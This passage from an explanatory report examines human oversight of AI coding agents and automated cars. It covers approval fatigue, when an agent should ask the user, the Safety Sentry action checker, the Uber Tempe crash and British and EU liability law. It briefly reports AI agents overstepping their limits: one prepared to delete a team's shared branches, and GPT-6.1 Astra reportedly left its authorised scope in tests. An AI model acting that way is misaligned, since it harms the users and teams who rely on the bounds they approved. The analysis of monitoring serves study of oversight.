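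| Find out whether review still works | Plant known errors; track whether approvals get faster as tasks get harder | Audit past decisions |
| Keep skills and motives intact | Let users choose whether to see the agent's answer at all | Schedule regular work without AI; stop rewarding volume; separate reviewers from those who benefit from approval |

Several of these measures could backfire. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse the data, and that users may dislike a system designed to make them rely on it less. Asking people to justify each approval would also be too burdensome at hundreds of prompts a day, so the number of prompts has to be cut first. Anthropic's automated check does this, and "automated pre-checks" are on Mitchell and colleagues' list. Auto mode gives the user less to review, but Mitchell and colleagues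 also want the remaining reviews to be harder to rush and the reviewers to stay in practice.

They answer three opposing views. The first is that the effects on thinking are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The distinction is sound, but the evidence that supervision harms people over time is limited. It includes users' own accounts and an early brain-activity study of essay writing, a very different task from supervising a coding agent.

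Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but say that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and are useless to someone too tired to read them. They add that interface changes cannot correct a workload that leaves no time for review. This is their most convincing reply, and the fall in detection during the tester study supports it.

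The third objection is that future systems will share people's goals closely enough to make oversight unnecessary. The paper answers that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that people will still want conflicting things. It also argues that training on users' preferences cannot replace oversight if those users already approve too easily. None of this shows that a person must check each command. An organisation could accept the whole argument and still use software to check commands, provided someone could still judge whether the software was doing it well.

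### When a question is worth asking

If people can review only a few actions properly, the agent has to choose them well. Four criteria recur in the research and in the products:

- Reversibility is whether the user can undo the action. Deleting a temporary file matters less than deleting the only copy of a database.
- Reach is who and what the action affects. A change on the developer's own computer can inconvenience one person, while a change to a shared server can stop a whole team.
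- Uncertainty is how likely the agent is to have misunderstood the request.
- Cost is the money or work that a wrong action would waste, compared with the trouble of answering a question.

Reversibility, reach and cost determine how bad a mistake would be, and uncertainty determines how likely it is, so the criteria fit LookOut's expected-utility rule. An agent that is unsure about the name of a temporary file should just choose one. If it is fairly sure about which customer records to delete, it should still ask. It may also be able to settle the doubt by searching, the choice at the centre of *When Should AI Agents Ask?*

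The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed used similar criteria to decide whether to approve an action: its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. The researchers advise designers to make it clearer whether an action can be reversed, and not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend giving users two ways to refuse, one that rejects a single action and one that rules out the whole approach.

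What the agent asks also matters. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Asking "Should I delete only your copies, or the team's as well?" would have made the choice clear to the user, whereas a prompt showing the delete command would have obscured it with technical detail.

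In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) tested one way to decide when an agent should ask the user. Their system, also called Safety Sentry, is a small language model that examines each action before the agent takes it and chooses whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. Many earlier checks only label actions safe or unsafe, so they treat a payment with no amount the same way as an attempt to steal passwords, even though the user could supply the missing amount and should never be asked about the theft.

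The researchers defined 14 situations to train and test the model. In four, the model should carry out the task, such as reading data or making one small change. In five, it should ask a question first because information is missing, authority is unclear, the effect would be serious and irreversible, the target is ambiguous, or an assumption has not been checked. In the other five, it should refuse, for example when the task involves leaking data, tampering with audit records or deliberately disrupting a service.

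The model estimates a probability for each choice: p(E) for execute, p(A) for ask and p(R) for refuse. It refuses if p(R) is the highest. Otherwise it calculates

q = p(E) / [p(E) + p(A)]

and executes the action if q is at least as high as a threshold, or asks if it is lower. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Then q is 0.67, so the system asks at the paper's main threshold of 0.68 but would execute the action at 0.50. Raising the threshold produces more questions without changing what the system refuses. The best balance between the two kinds of error came at 0.78 for a service that stores passwords and 0.38 for one that handles support tickets.

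Chen and colleagues tested the model on 1,436 actions. Just under half came from workplace software such as chat, file sharing and patient records, and the researchers adapted the rest from five existing test sets. The table compares the model with two general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced.

| | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.0% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
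| Asked when it should have executed | 5.1% | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 5.0% | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Refused when it should have refused | 92.7% | 82.1% | 52.0% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry, because the researchers had trained it on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules as the test, while the other models received only instructions. On an email service that was not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and it asked about 16.5% of the actions it should have executed. It took account of users' stated preferences much better than the general models, though it made more mistakes when those preferences were contradictory or out of date. Each check added 1.57 seconds to the 3.75 seconds the agent needed for a step.

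Actions that called for a question made up 34% of the test, probably far more than in ordinary work. If only 20 actions in 1,000 needed a question and the rest were safe to execute, then at the error rates above the user would see about 19 useful questions and 49 unnecessary ones, instead of 1,000 prompts. No people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether users would read these prompts more carefully or answer them better. Language models also wrote the original labels, although the researchers reviewed the whole test set.

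### Limits on the screen and limits in force

Approving a plan or granting a permission is useful only if the agent stays within it. Otherwise, the displayed scope misinforms the user. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

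Users can also mistake a written instruction for an enforced restriction. Developers often write rules for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads as part of its instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in such files with the permission controls built into the software. By its strict standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a control that could enforce them. A permission rule can block a particular command or file, but it does not inspect what a file contains. It therefore cannot enforce "never commit secrets", and that instruction depends on the model following it.

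Permission buttons can mislead in a similar way. In the ordinary interface that *Options, Not Clicks* tested, "Always Allow" gave the agent unrestricted use of a whole tool, even if the user meant to allow only one folder or recipient. The researchers' alternative attached a specific boundary to every such permission. People could still click without reading, but doing so granted the agent less access.

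Many developers seem to want such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. Willison also wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. In the online shop, the developer could give the agent a copy of the database and withhold the password to the real one. The agent could then test its conversion of the 40,000 dates, and a command approved by mistake would damage only the copy.

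## Who answers when the handover fails: British and European law

A person who fails to supervise an automated car may face a criminal charge. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was behind the wheel.

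The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
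| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and held back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down until about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
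| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the wheel |

Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. When a hazard required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within Uber's limit could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car covered less than four metres between the alert and the collision.

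Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records show her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

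### What Uber removed

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's software disabled both whenever the software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes were not able to prioritize one system's commands if they conflicted with the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, and the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test on a closed course also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

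Uber had also removed the second employee, who until autumn 2017 sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. It gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors could check operators' videos but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, so the company had evidence that the problem went beyond one person. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

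The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019) notes that her office did not explain why. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

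### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's examples include Air France 447 and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because the control room gave them misleading information about the water level. Early headlines blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors and not the designers'. Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive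 overdoses. Its technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the public heard of the overdoses, months of investigation had traced them to the software. She concludes that people are most likely to blame the operator immediately after a highly publicised accident.

The Tempe case fits this idea only in part. Vasquez had working brakes and a clear view, and she broke a rule she knew, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, as Mackworth's clock experiments showed, and had disabled the automatic braking and removed the colleague that might have made up for her inattention. The concept can apply even though she was at fault, and it explains why a crash with many causes led to one criminal conviction.

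### How people divide blame

Experiments have tested whether the public shifts blame towards the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied which was a person and which a machine.

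In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into the pedestrian, so only one of them made a mistake. Participants blamed the driver who made it, whether human or machine. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both were at fault. When one was a person and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. Both also failed in Tempe, where the software did not avoid Herzberg and Vasquez did not correct it.

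Other experiments find harsher judgments of machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in two studies that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for similar mistakes, even in situations that were harder for the car. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) found that people reacted more severely when the automation caused a crash than when the human did.

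The findings may be compatible, because Franklin's group compared a car driving itself with a person driving another car, while Awad's group put the person and the automated system in the same car. People may expect more of a machine than of a human driver and still excuse it when a human beside it could have stepped in. However, all three groups used written scenarios, so participants read a few lines about a crash rather than hearing weeks of evidence about how a company designed its product.

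A jury in Miami did hear such evidence in the case of Naibel Benavides. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Benavides and Dillon Angulo were standing beside, killing her and badly injuring him. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

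In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, but the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total it owed to about $243 million. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award may not be final.

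The split resembles Awad's result, since both sides had failed and the person received more of the blame. But one verdict cannot confirm a general tendency, and McGee may have deserved the larger share. The case also shows an advantage of civil courts, which can divide fault by percentage. A criminal court must find each defendant guilty or not guilty, and in Tempe only one of the two possible defendants faced a charge.

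Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with manufacturers, and that legislators may need to set the rules beforehand. Britain has tried to do this.

### The user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role for the person in the driver's seat of a car that is driving itself. *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) calls this person the user-in-charge. A person has this role only if the government has authorised the car's self-driving feature, the feature is on, and the person is in a position to take control of the car but is not controlling it.

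The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, is not guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. According to the law firm SHMA, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine this company or suspend its authorisation, but it is not prosecuted as if it were the driver. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays victims when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

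The law otherwise treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The immunity does not cover their condition or qualifications, so they must still be sober and hold a licence. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if they choose to get out and leave the car there. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the car so that the feature works where it should not.

The person also commits an offence if, when they switch the feature on, it would be obvious to a careful user that the car's condition makes automated driving dangerous. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Condition includes the sensors as well as the tyres and brakes. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of a lorry that leaves its depot with a sensor covered in dirt and then fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators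 would probably ask why anyone had let it leave.

When the car issues a transition demand, the Act's name for a takeover request, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity until the transition period ends. They then become answerable for the car's driving, even if they have not touched the controls.

### One journey under the Act

Suppose a woman drives home on a motorway in an authorised car. The transition period is ten seconds, the minimum wait in the UN regulation described earlier, though a British authorisation could specify a different period.

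| Time | What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| 17:40 | She drives onto the motorway | She does |
| 17:45 | She switches on the feature with a visibly bald tyre | She does, for the tyre |
| 17:52 | The car changes lanes without signalling | The company |
| 18:10:00 | The car issues a transition demand, but she is absorbed in a film | The company, for the driving |
| 18:10:06 | The car follows a lorry too closely | The company |
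| 18:10:10 | The transition period ends and she has not responded | She loses her immunity |
| 18:10:14 | The car stops dangerously, in breach of its authorisation | The company, and she is immune again for this |
| 18:20 | She drives on by hand | She does |
| 18:35 | She parks illegally and walks away | She does |

The entry for 18:10:14 depends on an exception in the Act. A car must deal safely with a user who does not take over, and if its failure to do so results in an offence, the user-in-charge keeps her immunity. Even without this exception, treating her as the driver under the Act does not mean she brought about everything the car did. A court would compare her with a driver who had behaved as she did. A driver who watched a film in a moving car would probably be guilty of an offence, but not necessarily responsible for every mistake the car made.

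The result changes if she takes the wheel at 18:10:06 and hits the lorry a second later. She is no longer the user-in-charge, but the car had already driven too close. The Act protects her if the offence resulted from what the car did earlier. She loses that protection if her own driving after she took over also contributed and fell below that of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Those circumstances ought to include how little time she had to understand the road. The simulator studies described earlier suggest that few people could understand it fully after one second.

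She also has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If she relies on the exception for a dangerous stop, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Her defence could therefore depend on the car's data, which the company is likely to hold. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies access to this data as one of the main unsettled questions for insurers. If the crash happened at about the moment the period ended, the two sides could dispute which came first, even with a log as precise as the UN regulation requires.

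### What is in force

As of late 2026, the immunity is mostly a plan. The user-in-charge sections were not in force when the Act became law, and they apply only to authorised cars. The government will decide whether to authorise a car partly on the basis of a statement of safety principles, which takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that the government still has to analyse responses to its draft and a consultation on the rest of the framework should follow around the turn of the year. Mondaq expects wider use of self-driving cars from 2027.

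The draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that this is higher than the standard of an average driver, who may be tired or distracted.

The marketing rules will take effect first. From 7 January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026), companies may use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" to promote a vehicle only if the government has authorised it as automated. Breaches can lead to a fine or up to two years in prison. A company could not call a Level 2 system "Full Self-Driving", even with "(Supervised)" after it. "Autopilot" is not on the list of restricted terms, although the government can add to the list. The Act also makes it an offence to make other claims likely to mislead people about whether a car can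 drive itself.

This restriction supports the division of responsibility because a driver who wrongly believes that a Level 2 car is self-driving may behave like a user-in-charge without having a user-in-charge's immunity.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The British Act sets out who is answerable at each moment of a journey. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or sorts emergency patients by urgency, to design them so that a person can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with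 the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them mainly to the EU's vehicle approval rules. Other laws, not Article 14, determine who must compensate a person harmed by a system.

These duties are not yet binding. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

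The main objection is that an organisation can name an overseer without making oversight work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee government software. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, so the policies can make faulty software look acceptable while shifting the blame to the people using it. He would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use a system.

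The wording on automation bias is especially open to this objection. In their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions do not prevent it. An overseer could be fully aware of the bias and still approve a wrong recommendation at the end of a long shift.

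Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so naming an overseer is not enough. A regulator could interpret this to mean that a company must test whether ordinary users catch planted errors at a realistic workload. Uber would have struggled to pass such a test in Tempe, because its own checks had found operators using their phones. If regulators instead accept a stop button and a paragraph about bias in the manual, Green's criticism will apply in full.

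### Responsibility and the missed signal

The British immunity ends once the car has correctly issued a transition demand and the transition period has run out, whether or not the user-in-charge noticed the demand. Some people will miss it or respond too late, because takeover times vary widely.

There are good reasons for a rule like this. A car can record when a timed period ends, but nobody can later establish exactly what a person heard. If missing the signal were a complete excuse, a driver would also have less reason to stay awake and sober. The user-in-charge has agreed to a limited duty to respond to the car's signal, which people can perform much more reliably than Vasquez's duty to watch for a rare failure.

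Elish's discussion of aircraft shows how such a rule can go wrong. Under the certification standard she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A ten-second period could shift blame to drivers in the same way if regulators treated it as proof that ten seconds was enough.

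Whether the transfer is fair therefore depends on what happens when drivers miss the signal. If the car stops safely, a late driver may be questioned by the police, but nobody is hurt and there is little to blame the driver for. If it stops dangerously, the Act's exception returns responsibility to the company. The British rule is defensible because the car must still protect people after the driver has lost the immunity. Uber's car did not have to meet any such requirement. Its software alerted Vasquez a fifth of a second before impact, and the car had no backup if she failed to respond.

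Cases are harder when the driver responds in time but badly. A user-in-charge who takes the wheel as asked after three seconds loses the benefit of the car's safe stop and has to answer for their own driving, while one who ignores the signal keeps that benefit. Courts could reduce this unfairness by giving weight to how little a person knows just after a handover. Regulators could also require the company to show, with ordinary drivers on real roads, that the handover period is long enough for drivers to understand the traffic as well as take the wheel.
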